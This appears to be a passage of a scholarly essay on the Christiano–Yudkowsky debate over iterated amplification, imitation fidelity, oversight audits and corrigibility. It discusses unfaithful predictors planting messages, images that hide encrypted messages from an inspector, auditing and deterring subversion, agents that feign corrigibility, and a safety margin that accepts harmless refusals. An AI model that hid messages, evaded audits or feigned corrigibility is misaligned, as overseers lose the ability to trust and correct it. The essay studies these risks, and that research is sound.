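Later evidence partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and data on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The best classifiers correctly labelled nearly 100 per cent of unaltered pictures but only a little over 70 per cent of pictures altered to fool them. Robustness improved with scale, as Christiano had guessed, and the trend levelled off at about 90 per cent. Human accuracy also levelled off near there, because some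 attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. But reaching 90 per cent by scaling alone would be impractical, which is close to what Yudkowsky had said about realistic amounts of computing power. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against machine learning systems, calls progress slow even on such toy problems and argues that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define and to solve.

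The game of Go provides a test of Christiano's advice to retrain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The programs won more than 97 per cent of their games by luring KataGo into blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts could learn to provoke the same blunders without a computer's help. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. However, KataGo does not imitate anyone, and its opponents were deliberately searching for its errors. Its average performance over ordinary games remained superhuman, so the results are consistent with both Christiano's claim about totals and Yudkowsky's claim that an optimiser can find the exceptions.

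### A hundred rounds

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises a worry that many readers of the proposal had. Imitation might lose many small details and produce an agent that is mostly aligned but wrong in several subtle ways. These errors may be tolerable after one round but not after a hundred.

The loss can be worse than an equal amount in each round. Suppose again that H always asks three subquestions, and that each distillation adds a departure with a probability of at most d. Let e[n] be the probability that A[n] departs from what the ideal team of people would have answered. The amplified system goes wrong if any of its three helpers does, and the next agent learns to reproduce the results, mistakes included. In the worst case, then,

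e[n+1] ≤ 3e[n] + d.

Starting from e[0] = d, the limits are 4d, 13d and so on, up to 88,573d for A[10]. The multipliers of d equal the team sizes. For A[100] the limit is about 7.7 × 10^47 times d, so by then closeness to the original people guarantees nothing unless d is below about 10^−48.

H might well notice a bad answer and throw it away, so the actual loss depends on whether the amplified system removes errors faster than distillation adds them. One way to remove them, which the FAQ calls reliability amplification, is to combine agents that are right, say, 80 per cent of the time into a system that is almost always right. For example, H could put the same question to one copy after another until one answer is ten votes ahead. If the copies err independently and there is only one possible wrong answer, that answer wins about one time in a million.

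In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used such a vote to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with a small language model. Their version had 20 disks and took more than a million moves. Without voting, a model that makes one error per thousand moves would have almost no chance of finishing. However, the model's first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if its errors were independent, until the researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. Every move in the puzzle also has a known correct answer.

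Errors in iterated amplification may also fail to be independent. A commenter on the FAQ pointed out that voting can correct a small random fraction of bad decisions but not correlated ones, and thought correlated ones were more likely when an AI's understanding is at fault. An amplified system uses copies of one model, so if that model has learned to put a back door into a certain kind of program, all the copies will vote for the back door.

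Zhu first conceded the point about a hundred rounds. He said imitation was meant to give each new agent a starting point, and most of the assurance was supposed to come from further training under oversight. A related worry was that subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe. Zhu replied that people's own mistakes might do so too, and that the agenda aimed only at agents that do not try to cause one. This is a fair reply about accidental mistakes, but it doesn't address an imitator that differs subtly from the person in what it is trying to do.

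### Yudkowsky's conditions

Near the end of his critique, Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. He stated these conditions in terms of D-imitations of people and DD-imitations of the systems built from them.

People would have to get AIs powerful enough to learn both kinds of imitation before unaligned AIs ended the world. Both kinds would have to robustly preserve the goodness of the people they imitate, despite being imperfect. D-imitations would also have to combine into something capable of a "pivotal act", his term for an action that decisively changes the world's situation, in a way that let the good intentions of the parts govern the whole. DD-imitation would have to preserve that as well. Finally, people would need a way to get faithful imitations out of the AIs that learn them, either by trusting a single AI or by combining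 many untrusted ones without needing too much computing or too many samples of human behaviour.

The same D has to satisfy all of these conditions, and Eli's dilemma applies to any choice of D. Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano's answer to one objection always seemed to make another difficulty worse, and that he could see no consistent setting of all the variables at which the scheme worked. He expected that a real attempt would never start if the developers waited for enough computing power and human samples, would fail if they used weak AIs as imitators, and would kill the developers if they used a superintelligence.

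## How an imitator's fidelity could be checked, and at what cost

Yudkowsky's last condition was that people could get faithful imitations from AIs they had no reason to trust. To do that, they need a way to tell faithful imitators from unfaithful ones. The methods discussed in 2018 were mostly for training imitators, but the training score could also be used to check fidelity.

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that such a score should be measurable and should rise whenever their question-answering system, A, gives answers more like those of the person it learned from. They also wanted a strict statistical guarantee that A would eventually give good answers robustly, making no significant mistakes after a certain period. They knew of no research into which human tasks a machine could imitate with any guarantee.

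### Distinguishers

One candidate method was the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The distinguisher, B, is trained to tell the answers of the imitator, A, from the person's, and A is trained to make B guess wrong. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues trained a dialogue system this way and compared the distinguisher to the human judge in a Turing test.

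Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example of a flaw that a distinguisher can easily detect. Suppose the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot. The distinguisher only has to check whether the grid is right, so it detects the failure immediately, and the developers learn that the imitation is bad.

Training can go wrong even with a competent distinguisher. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano pointed out that the imitator, A, and the distinguisher, B, are playing a repeated game. If B only learns to beat A's latest strategy, the two may cycle indefinitely, so B should train against all the strategies A has used so far. He also considered a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn how. B may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. The AI then spends its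 effort chasing stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano's remedy was for the human to stop collecting stars. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* generalizes this remedy by having the operator carry out a task in a way designed to be easy to imitate, but B still has to detect when the imitation fails.

An imitator's errors can be very hard to detect. Suppose half of the answers B sees come from the person and half from A. The best possible B guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the person and A. When d is one in a million, B is right 50.00005 per cent of the time. Real distinguishers do worse. Taylor and colleagues noted that if B can judge grammar but not content, A will learn only to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. In a 2016 MIRI talk, *Using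 Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor asked whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much. A smarter imitator could do very non-human things to a picture as long as they were too subtle for the distinguisher to detect.

Making the inspecting system smarter than the system it checks may not be enough either. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that draws cats and hides messages to a third party in the lowest-order bits of the image, encrypted with the third party's public key. In a picture with no message those bits would be random, and without the private key the encrypted text looks random too. Unless the inspecting system can break the encryption, it cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, however much smarter it is.

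Adversarial training neither rewards nor penalises A for hiding messages, so an A that simply copied the person would score just as well as one that hid them. This is somewhat reassuring if A has no purposes of its own, but an unfaithful imitator might need only one undetected departure from the person's behaviour to achieve its aims.

### Scoring by probability

The other candidate needs no distinguisher. A outputs a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person actually wrote. Arbital calls this retrodiction. This score penalises hidden messages. If A gives a share s of its probability to answers the person never writes, it has that much less for the answers she does write, and its average score is lower than an exact imitator's by at least −ln(1 − s), which is about s when s is small. The penalty applies even if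 nobody recognises the bad answers or sees one.

The difficulty is computing the probability. A variational autoencoder, a kind of model Kingma and Welling described in 2013, produces an answer from hidden choices, much as a writer might settle on a theme and a structure before choosing the words. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the hidden choices that could have led to it, and this sum is usually far too long to compute. So a second network estimates from the finished answer which hidden choices probably led to it, which is enough to compute a lower bound on the probability.

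This works only if the second network can run the process backwards, and Taylor and colleagues called the restriction to "reversible" algorithms fairly strict. Suppose a person picks a passphrase at random from an enormous list and writes down only its hash. An imitator can do the same, but to show that her hash was at all likely, the second network would have to recover the passphrase, which is practically impossible. Taylor and colleagues asked whether extra information could make such tasks reversible. Here, it would help if she also wrote down the passphrase.

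The scores are also hard to interpret. An average of −50 might be the best any model could do with an unpredictable writer, or it might come from a model that fails every Sudoku.

### A million predictors

In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky described a scheme for testing many imitators against each other, which came from an earlier conversation with Christiano. Developers train a million powerful predictors, diverse enough that at least one has the sole aim of predicting faithfully. They compare the predictions, test any cases where they diverge on real people, and discard the unfaithful predictors. If a predictor is accurate for a long time before making a deliberately bad prediction, that prediction diverges from the others, and the developers pause the system to run the test.

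To estimate what checking fidelity would require, Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy of imitated people who exchange 10^15 messages, of which 10^9 are opportunities for an attack. At each opportunity, an unfaithful predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a message it chooses. This plants about 1,000 such messages per run on average, even though the predictor looks almost perfect at any single opportunity.

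The predictor has to take that millionth from the messages a person might really send. If a faithful predictor gives a real message probability p, the unfaithful one gives it 0.999999p. Each check against a real person therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the unfaithful predictor by 0.999999, and N checks multiply them by

(1 − 10^−6)^N ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000).

A million checks reduce the unfaithful predictor's odds only by a factor of e, about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1000:1 against it takes 1,000,000 × ln 1000 checks, or about 6.9 million, which Yudkowsky rounded to seven million.

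He then doubled the figure because there are a million predictors. Some of them can in effect bet on which real messages will appear, by giving some too much probability and others too little. By luck, about a thousand in a million could gain a 1000:1 advantage this way, and cancelling it takes another seven million checks. A Bayesian calculation gives much the same number. If one predictor in a million is faithful and all start with equal weight, the others' combined weight relative to the faithful one averages about 10^6 × (1 − 10^−6)^N after N checks, whatever bets they make. After 14 million checks this is about 0.8, so the faithful predictor slightly outweighs the rest combined. A thousandfold lead would take nearly 21 million checks.

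Each check takes one person a day of thinking. Yudkowsky thought that finding even 100 people trustworthy enough for the system would be a huge demand, and 100 people working every day would need more than 380 years to do 14 million checks. A million people could finish in two weeks, but someone would have to vouch for all of them. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano accepting that this might be a gigantic government project, and Christiano confirmed that needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker.

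Yudkowsky suspected that every bad predictor would need its own 14 million checks. One check normally tests all the predictors at once, so this would be true only if they misbehaved in different situations. Checking a million bad predictors would then take 1.4 × 10^13 days of thought, or nearly five years of work by everyone alive.

Christiano's best guess was far lower, at a constant number of samples (O(1)) per bad predictor under plausible assumptions. He gave no method, and called it a tricky maths problem that was not very scary compared with the others.

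Yudkowsky also could not see how to compare the predictors without a table from each one listing a probability for every possible message, which no physical computer could hold. He acknowledged that there might be a way around this, and for much of the problem there is. Updating the odds requires only the probability that each predictor assigned to the message the person actually sent. To find disagreements, developers can sample messages from one predictor and compute the probabilities that the others assign to them. This takes computing power but no human time. It does require that the predictors can compute the probability of a given message, which is the same difficulty that arises with retrodiction.

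Imperfect imitation is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a person writes "begin" and "start" equally often, and an honest predictor puts "begin" at 49 per cent. This small mistake lowers its average logarithmic score by about 2 × 10^−4 per message. An unfaithful predictor that gives both words the right probability but plants its message with a probability of one in a million loses only about 10^−6. More checks would therefore favour the wrong predictor. Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no obvious way to carry out the scheme at all with imperfect imitations. Christiano thought that people could probably overcome this too, because problems of this kind were either impossible or radically easier than most of alignment.

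Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to agreement on computing power. Running a million predictors takes about a million times as much computation as running one. Yudkowsky thought a slowdown of about 20 to 1 might be tolerable, while Christiano considered an approach with even a tenfold slowdown almost totally doomed. Christiano had hoped to avoid the extra computation with an implicit ensemble, a single model that represents many predictors without running each of them, but by 2018 he had become quite pessimistic about training one. He also suspected that a million predictors would not be enough. He explained that he had offered the ensemble as one of three possible approaches, never as a necessary ingredient, and that he now had more hope for verification and transparency.

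### Asking only when the models disagree

The scheme, as Yudkowsky described it, tries to identify the unfaithful predictors and discard them. Later theory suggests that stopping them from acting can be enough. Taylor and colleagues had discussed an early version of this idea, called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, answers when they all agree, and otherwise reports that the case is ambiguous so that a human can label it. Efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee required one hypothesis in the set to be correct.

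Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extended the approach to imitating a person who behaves partly at random. Their imitator starts with a finite or infinite list of models of the person and updates the probability of each model as it observes her. At every step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most credible models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the person choose instead. For example, if one of two such models gives a pair of actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives each action 0.5, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.4, and lets the person choose with probability 0.1.

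Suppose the credible models in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy are one faithful predictor and one unfaithful one. The planted message gets probability zero because the faithful predictor gives it zero. Each real message keeps 0.999999 of its proper probability, and the imitator asks a person with the remaining probability. Over 10^9 vulnerable messages, this takes about 1,000 days of human thought per run, and nobody has to find out which predictor was unfaithful. This makes Christiano's optimism about the number of samples needed look more reasonable. However, if many unfaithful predictors each take a millionth of the probability from different real messages, the missing shares add up, and a million such predictors could make the imitator ask every time.

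The proofs cover a world that never resets. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the learner could start over after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the true model of the person is on the list and, for their strongest results, that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let w be the initial weight of the true model. A setting, α, determines how credible a model must be for the imitator to consult it. The true model then stays among those consulted for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9 per cent if α is a thousandth of w. If θ[t] is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of available actions, then

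expected sum of θ[t]^3 over all t ≤ |A| α^−3 (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely.

Their main result is that if a bad event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in control throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, as long as the true model is among those consulted. As with an exact copy, nobody has to define the event in advance. But the protection is much weaker than with an exact copy, because the limit on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm of its original probability.

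In a toy example, the imitator behaved much better than the theory guarantees. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with about three-eighths of the steps calling for a recommendation, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula above limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10^50. At the same settings, the limit on bad events is below 1 only for events that the agent would cause with probability below about e^(−6 × 10^19), so in practice it covers things she would never do.

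### How many questions a real person would have to answer

Christiano examined this result in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced it. He constructed a hard case with N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single wrong model objects to the right action. The imitator has to ask every time because the models always disagree and it can't tell which disagreement matters. The number of questions therefore grows as 1/w. Christiano put w below 2^(−10^14) for a human, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

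Cohen agreed that the dependence could not be better than that in general, and said his own bound was worse. But he thought the case was preposterous as a description of the real world. He argued that most wrong models would mispredict early and often, so a modest amount of data would eliminate them. The important quantity, in his view, is the correct model's weight relative to that of the treacherous models that remain.

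Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that depends on this ratio. Suppose the malign models together hold at most a share M of the initial belief, and the correct model at least a share C. For a yes-or-no choice by a person who never acts at random, the imitator answers when one side outweighs the other by more than M, since the malign models cannot have tipped such a balance. It also answers when the surviving models are unanimous, and otherwise it asks. While plenty of models remain, each question eliminates about half of the total weight. Once only about M is left, each question removes at least one model, of weight C or more. The total number of questions is roughly

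log(1/M) + M/C.

If M is one in a thousand and C is one in a million, that is about a thousand questions. Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for such people, and expected something like (M/C)^2 for people who act partly at random. But he thought there was a significant chance that M/C was 2^100 or more, and that Yudkowsky would say the same. He also expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case consulting many hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for every answer. He also asked whether it is always safe to stop and wait for a person, since all the trustworthy systems might stop at once.

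Christiano also saw a difficulty for iterated amplification. If developers want catastrophes to be at most 1 + r times as likely as they would be with the person in control, he thought the number of questions would have to grow at least as fast as 1/r. A tree of N imitated people may need an r of about 1/N, which would require roughly as many questions as there are people in the tree, so the imitator would save no work. He thought there might be a way around this but had not worked it out.

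Cohen and colleagues wrote that a main weakness of their result is that it requires a correct model, because any computational model of a person will differ from the real one. Their theory therefore doesn't resolve the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about imperfect imitations. They thought it plausible that an imitator would stay safe if the best approximation on its list rarely did anything bad, but they did not prove it.

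*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the cautious imitator to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise an agent for straying from an imitation of people. An agent searching for high reward can exploit strange behaviour that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is not confident enough to rule out. If the agent is instead penalised for straying from the cautious imitator, and α is small enough, the constraint is at least as strong as if it were penalised for straying from the trusted person, provided again that the true model is on the list. The agent must also be free to decline to act.

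Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, wanted the learner to perform well and also avoid disaster. Without help this is hopeless, because an untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low reward, and the learner cannot tell which. Their agent can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They proved that both its average shortfall against the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks tend to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible and no situation ever recurs exactly. But if situations vary along n dimensions, their upper bound on the average shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the bound to about 3 per cent of its initial value when n is 1, but only to about 53 per cent when n is 10, and the situations a human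 engineer deals with surely vary in more than ten ways.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain from unfamiliar cases. This can also work when there are few dimensions, but if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

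## Christiano's answer: imperfect imitators under strong oversight

Since he could not rely on exact imitation, Christiano wanted an agent that could be much duller than a person without becoming dangerous.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano had described one way to use a limited imitator in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an earlier essay on Arbital. He thought approval training suited weak agents, which probably could not fool their user, and imitation suited powerful agents, which could do whatever the user does. But he expected real systems to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so a machine might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

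His solution was a game with three players. Hugh, a person, performs a task, such as writing a clear explanation. Arthur, an AI, makes its own attempt, and Eva, another AI, guesses which result is Hugh's. Training rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh, as in ordinary adversarial imitation. Unlike in that setup, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, though he must always do the task properly.

This fixes the case of the robot that imitates best by knocking over its blocks. That robot needed ten seconds to stack them, while the person took three. Suppose the person now takes ten seconds too, and still fails in 5 per cent of trials. A robot that fails in a fraction f of trials does the same thing as the person with probability 0.95(1 − f) + 0.05f, which equals 0.95 − 0.9f. The probability is highest when f = 0, so the best imitator always stacks the blocks.

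Christiano also worked out what it would mean if Arthur never learned the task. He assumed that Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Arthur from Hugh, who always succeeds. In effect, she has sorted all the ways of doing the task into Hugh's and Arthur's, and neither player can find a way to succeed that she would attribute to the other. Arthur therefore learns only what lies in the "intersection" of their abilities, which may be much less than either can do. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

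Christiano found the scheme reassuring because it doesn't train Arthur or Eva to bring about results in the world. They only play a guessing game, and Hugh does all the planning for the task. Hugh would also be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if Eva can recognise one, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur's training will discourage him from causing one.

However, Hugh has to understand what gives him away, so Eva must be able to explain her guesses or give him detailed feedback. The intersection also never includes anything Hugh can't do, so developers would still need a process like amplification to go beyond his abilities. Christiano was less certain that such a process would work here than with approval.

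### Dull agents and dangerous optimisation

By 2018 Christiano had a more general reason for tolerating poor imitators. He blamed misalignment on "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble", so he planned to start with weak agents without those pressures and avoid introducing any when combining the agents.

On this view, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. A helper that misreads a log file makes the amplified system less useful, which Christiano called a benign failure. He called it a malign failure if a helper searches for the reply most likely to make H install a back door, which is dangerous but takes some intelligence. He expected his imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place" and hoped amplification could make up for it. Yudkowsky had been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano whose only flaw was a slightly lower IQ. Christiano's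 standard is much easier to meet, because it allows any flaws that do not amount to working against people.

Christiano acknowledged that benign and malign failures are not always easy to separate. Suppose an AI predicts someone's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction would be harmless by itself, but the search would use all of the AI's intelligence to pursue a goal the person does not have. Christiano hoped the distinction would be clearer for agents that aim to be corrigible than for those that aim to be optimal, but he called this hope highly speculative.

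Harmless agents can also carry out a dangerous search together. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Eric Langlois, who won $3,000 of Christiano's prize, described how this might happen. H is likely to ask the copies what an action would lead to and how good that result would be, then ask the same about many other actions. If H misjudges some outcomes, this search may well find one of them. Langlois doubted that anyone could write rules for H that would prevent it. His winning argument was that a useful amplified system could probably perform any computation, so some inputs might make it run a program that none of its members understands. Limiting what each member sees protects the members, but it may make such an input harder for the system to notice.

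Yudkowsky made a similar point about a bureaucracy of people with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day. If the bureaucracy came to search for whatever won their approval, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he thought their real disagreement was about whether people can split difficult thinking into safe pieces.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method without blindly operating a larger program. Christiano thought such teams could do things he considered even harder. He suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

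Zhu's FAQ supports Christiano with a chain of estimates. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that a person can do in 100 years what someone 20 IQ points higher does in one. Then a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years. But the second assumption has to hold at every IQ level, which Yudkowsky would presumably deny. The estimate is also for one person who remembers everything, while the members of a bureaucracy have to pass on what they learn in notes.

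### Informed oversight

Christiano's answer to the X-and-only-X problem has two parts, informed oversight and reliability. Both need an overseer smarter than the agent, and he hoped amplification would provide one.

A smarter overseer may still not know enough to judge an agent's work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent, B, that wants to maximise some quantity U and oversees a weaker agent, A. When A produces an output y, B gives it a reward, B(y). If A cannot predict where B(y) differs from U(y), it does best by trying to maximise U. But A may have information that B lacks. In one of the examples that motivated the problem, B wants original art and A copies an existing picture. A knows where the picture came from, but B may not recognise it, even if B is the better artist.

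Christiano therefore wanted to give the overseer access to the agent's reasoning. He suggested training a second agent to explain the first. The two networks would share some of their internal numbers so that the explainer could use what the first agent knew. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the overseer to a tax auditor. The agent has to justify its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. Full audits take a lot of work, so the overseer performs them at random and severely penalises any sign of subversion.

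The penalty needed to deter subversion depends on how often audits detect it. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward from an undetected subversive action and loses L units from a detected one, and the overseer audits a fraction p of its actions. If audits always detect subversion, the expected reward from subversion is negative when L is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 1 per cent, L must be more than 99. If audits at that rate detect only a tenth of the subversive actions examined, L must be more than 999. No penalty can deter a kind of subversion that audits never detect, or an action that gives the agent control of the audits.

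So the scheme depends mostly on how good the audits are. According to the FAQ, each new agent should be stronger than the previous one but much weaker than the amplified system that audits it, so that each round takes "two steps forward" and "one step back". The FAQ acknowledges that an agent's explanations are not guaranteed to match its actual reasoning. But honesty is probably the easiest way to pass an audit, because false explanations, like a company's false accounts, tend not to add up. In 2018 there was no method for describing whatever a neural network was doing in terms people could understand, and Christiano was working on this problem more than on any other part of the agenda.

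Yudkowsky thought this problem was the whole of alignment. People can put some of their thoughts into words, but he believed much of their intelligence comes from processes they can't observe. Someone who could reason aloud about Go but could not learn from playing it would not be generally intelligent. An overseer would therefore have to inspect steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go" and determine whether they would add up to an aligned mind. He argued that anyone who knew how to do that could build an aligned AI directly. Christiano partly agreed. He thought people could probably also use any safe approach to amplification to build a safe but very expensive AI without amplification. He considered this a good reason to expect amplification to be hard, and he would have been happy if it had been their only point of disagreement.

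### Preventing the worst failures

Even a perfect overseer sees only the situations that come up in training. In February 2018 Christiano described three ways to prevent catastrophic failures in other situations. He considered all three very difficult but knew of no decisive objection to any of them.

One was adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the agent fail catastrophically and developers train the agent on the inputs it finds. But the search can miss failures that will eventually occur in the world. Christiano imagined a case in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

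Another was verification, which means proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. In 2018 researchers could do this only for small networks and simple properties, and nobody could define "catastrophe" precisely enough for a proof. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Researchers would still need to obtain that model, although the first round might need one only for a narrow range of questions.

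He also hoped that people could look inside the agent. For example, he imagined aliens who bred humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might always do as they were told, but only because they believed they would otherwise die. Testing their behaviour would not reveal this motive, but reading their thoughts might. Christiano argued that gradient descent can only make a part of a model intelligent if that part does something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so inspectors might find its source by studying the model on ordinary training data. But the inspection tools of 2018 mostly showed which visual patterns activated parts of an image classifier. Christiano warned against repeatedly removing the failures such tools revealed, since this might leave only the failures nobody could understand.

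These methods need an overseer that can recognise a catastrophic action, and the overseer is itself a trained system that makes mistakes. Christiano proposed that it test the current agent repeatedly. If the overseer fails 10 per cent of the time, then 10 per cent of its tests fail, but the agent does not necessarily behave catastrophically on 10 per cent of inputs. If each test independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, ten tests will all miss it about one time in ten billion. A commenter objected that the overseer might do well on average and still fail on the one agent that mattered. Christiano replied that about half of the overseer's training tasks would be tests of the current agent, so failing on that agent would lower its average. This helps only if someone can tell when a test has missed a flaw, but a test that finds nothing looks the same whether or not the agent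 has a flaw.

Later researchers tried adversarial training on a small problem. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 interview with AXRP, Ziegler said that the division of alignment into oversight and avoiding catastrophes came from Christiano. The interview discussed *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a project that trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People used a purpose-built tool to find injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. People then needed about twice as long to find another missed injury, but they still found some.

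Simply including catastrophes in the training score would give even less assurance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this limits catastrophes only on average, and only while the agent faces situations like those in training. An agent that plans may also have an objective that differs from its training score.

### What imitation was for

Zhu's FAQ combines these ideas into one training process. Each new agent imitates the amplified system, then receives rewards that the amplified system helps to set. It also faces "red teams" that construct situations in which it would benefit from subversion.

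Imitation provides little of the assurance, but it comes first because training by reward works badly if the agent never does anything worth rewarding. If the agent has to write 100 words and can choose each from 10,000, there are 10^400 possible answers, and random attempts will almost never produce a good one. In the comments on the FAQ, Christiano pointed out that developers can get a good example by asking the amplified system. The difficulty of finding good answers should then depend on how accurately the agent imitates rather than on the number of possible answers. For this purpose, the agent only has to come close enough to a good answer for the rewards to improve it.

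The rewards can also reflect more thought than H could give to every decision. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes that an agent should act as its overseer would recommend after long reflection, with many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The overseer's abilities can grow with the agent's, because each agent can help oversee its successor.

### A wide margin

Christiano used "catastrophic failure" to mean a failure that people could not recover from even if it happened in the lab. A model that has to avoid only such failures can leave what he called "an extremely wide safety margin". For example, if it is unsure whether deleting a file would be irreversible, it can leave the file alone. It will sometimes refuse to do harmless things, but these refusals do little damage.

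This works only if keeping the margin does not make the intended task much harder and developers can tell whether a model always keeps it or sometimes fails to. The second condition raises the worst-case problem again.

A commenter objected that the margin can't be separated from the task when the task is something like preventing nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of all the reasoning. The FAQ weakens this objection by setting a more modest goal than an AI that prevents nuclear wars. The goal is assistants that help about as much as 1,000 competent people working for ten years would, and that never try to harm or manipulate their operators. If such assistants gave bad advice and a war followed, Christiano would not count it as a failure of alignment.

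### The basin of corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explained why he expected an agent's motives to remain good over many rounds, which a safety margin does not account for. An agent that builds another usually tries to pass on its own preferences, including any errors. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the successor to know them better. Agents that start near corrigibility should therefore move closer to it, in what Christiano called a "broad basin of attraction". He compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, while others pictured a balance beam from which any misstep is fatal.

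The difference matters a great deal over a hundred rounds. Let x[n] be the distortion in the motives of A[n], and suppose each round adds d. Without correction, the distortion reaches 100d after a hundred rounds. If each round also removes half of the existing distortion, then

x[n+1] = x[n]/2 + d,

and starting from zero, it never exceeds 2d. But if amplification triples the distortion each round, as in the worst case for errors above, correction has to remove more than two thirds of it just to keep it bounded.

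The argument applies to what Christiano called an act-based agent, one that cares about what its overseer wants now. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. Another agent might accept correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it shares with the overseer. Christiano thought this was fragile, because a small difference in those goals would make the agent and the overseer adversaries.

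Christiano wrote that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect a machine from failing on unfamiliar inputs, and he did not claim that the basin would prevent every error. He put the chance of finding a clean, useful concept of corrigibility in advance at about 50–50.

### Is deference unnatural?

Yudkowsky also thought that corrigibility probably had a core simpler than the whole of human values. He doubted that training on human judgements would find this core, because he considered deference an "anti-natural" shape for a mind. He compared deference to believing that 51 is prime. A superintelligence could hold this belief, accept any resulting losses, never learn otherwise, and still reason well about everything else. But it would be very hard to produce such a mind by training on answers that people thought would be right if 51 were prime, because as the mind improved, it would keep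 finding reasons to drop the belief (51 is 3 × 17). Similarly, he expected almost any detailed way of thinking to lead away from deference as it became more capable. He could imagine a person with an IQ of 100 deferring to aliens who eat babies, but found it hard to imagine that deference lasting if the person's IQ rose to 1,000.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was asking whether an agent that is corrigible in one situation will remain so in another. For more than four years, he had not seriously considered relying on this. He wanted to know how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task. His position makes the worst-case techniques more important, since someone has to establish that the model behaves corrigibly on every input. Another commenter suspected that the broad basin contained agents that seem corrigible until they can turn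 on their overseers.

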